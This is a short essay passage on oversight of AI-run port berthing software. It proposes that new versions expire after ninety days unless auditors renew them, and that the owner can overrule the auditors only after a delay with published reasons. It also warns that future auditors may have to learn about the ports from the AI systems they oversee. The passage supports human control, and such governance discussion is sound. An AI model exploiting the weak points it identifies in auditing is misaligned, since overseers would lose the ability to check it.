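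The owner could at least make caution the default. Each new version of the berthing software might lose its permission to run after ninety days unless the auditors renewed it. If they didn't, the port would return to the last version that had passed. The owner could overrule the auditors, but only after waiting thirty days and publishing the reasons. Because an owner with undisputed authority could abolish these rules as easily as they made them, the rules would guard against the owner's haste and neglect much better than against a firm decision to ignore the auditors.

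The auditors also need to know enough to ask a follow-up question, like the one that caught out the team in the invented case. If the owner waits until the last harbour masters have retired, the new auditors will have to learn about the ports from the AI systems that run them.
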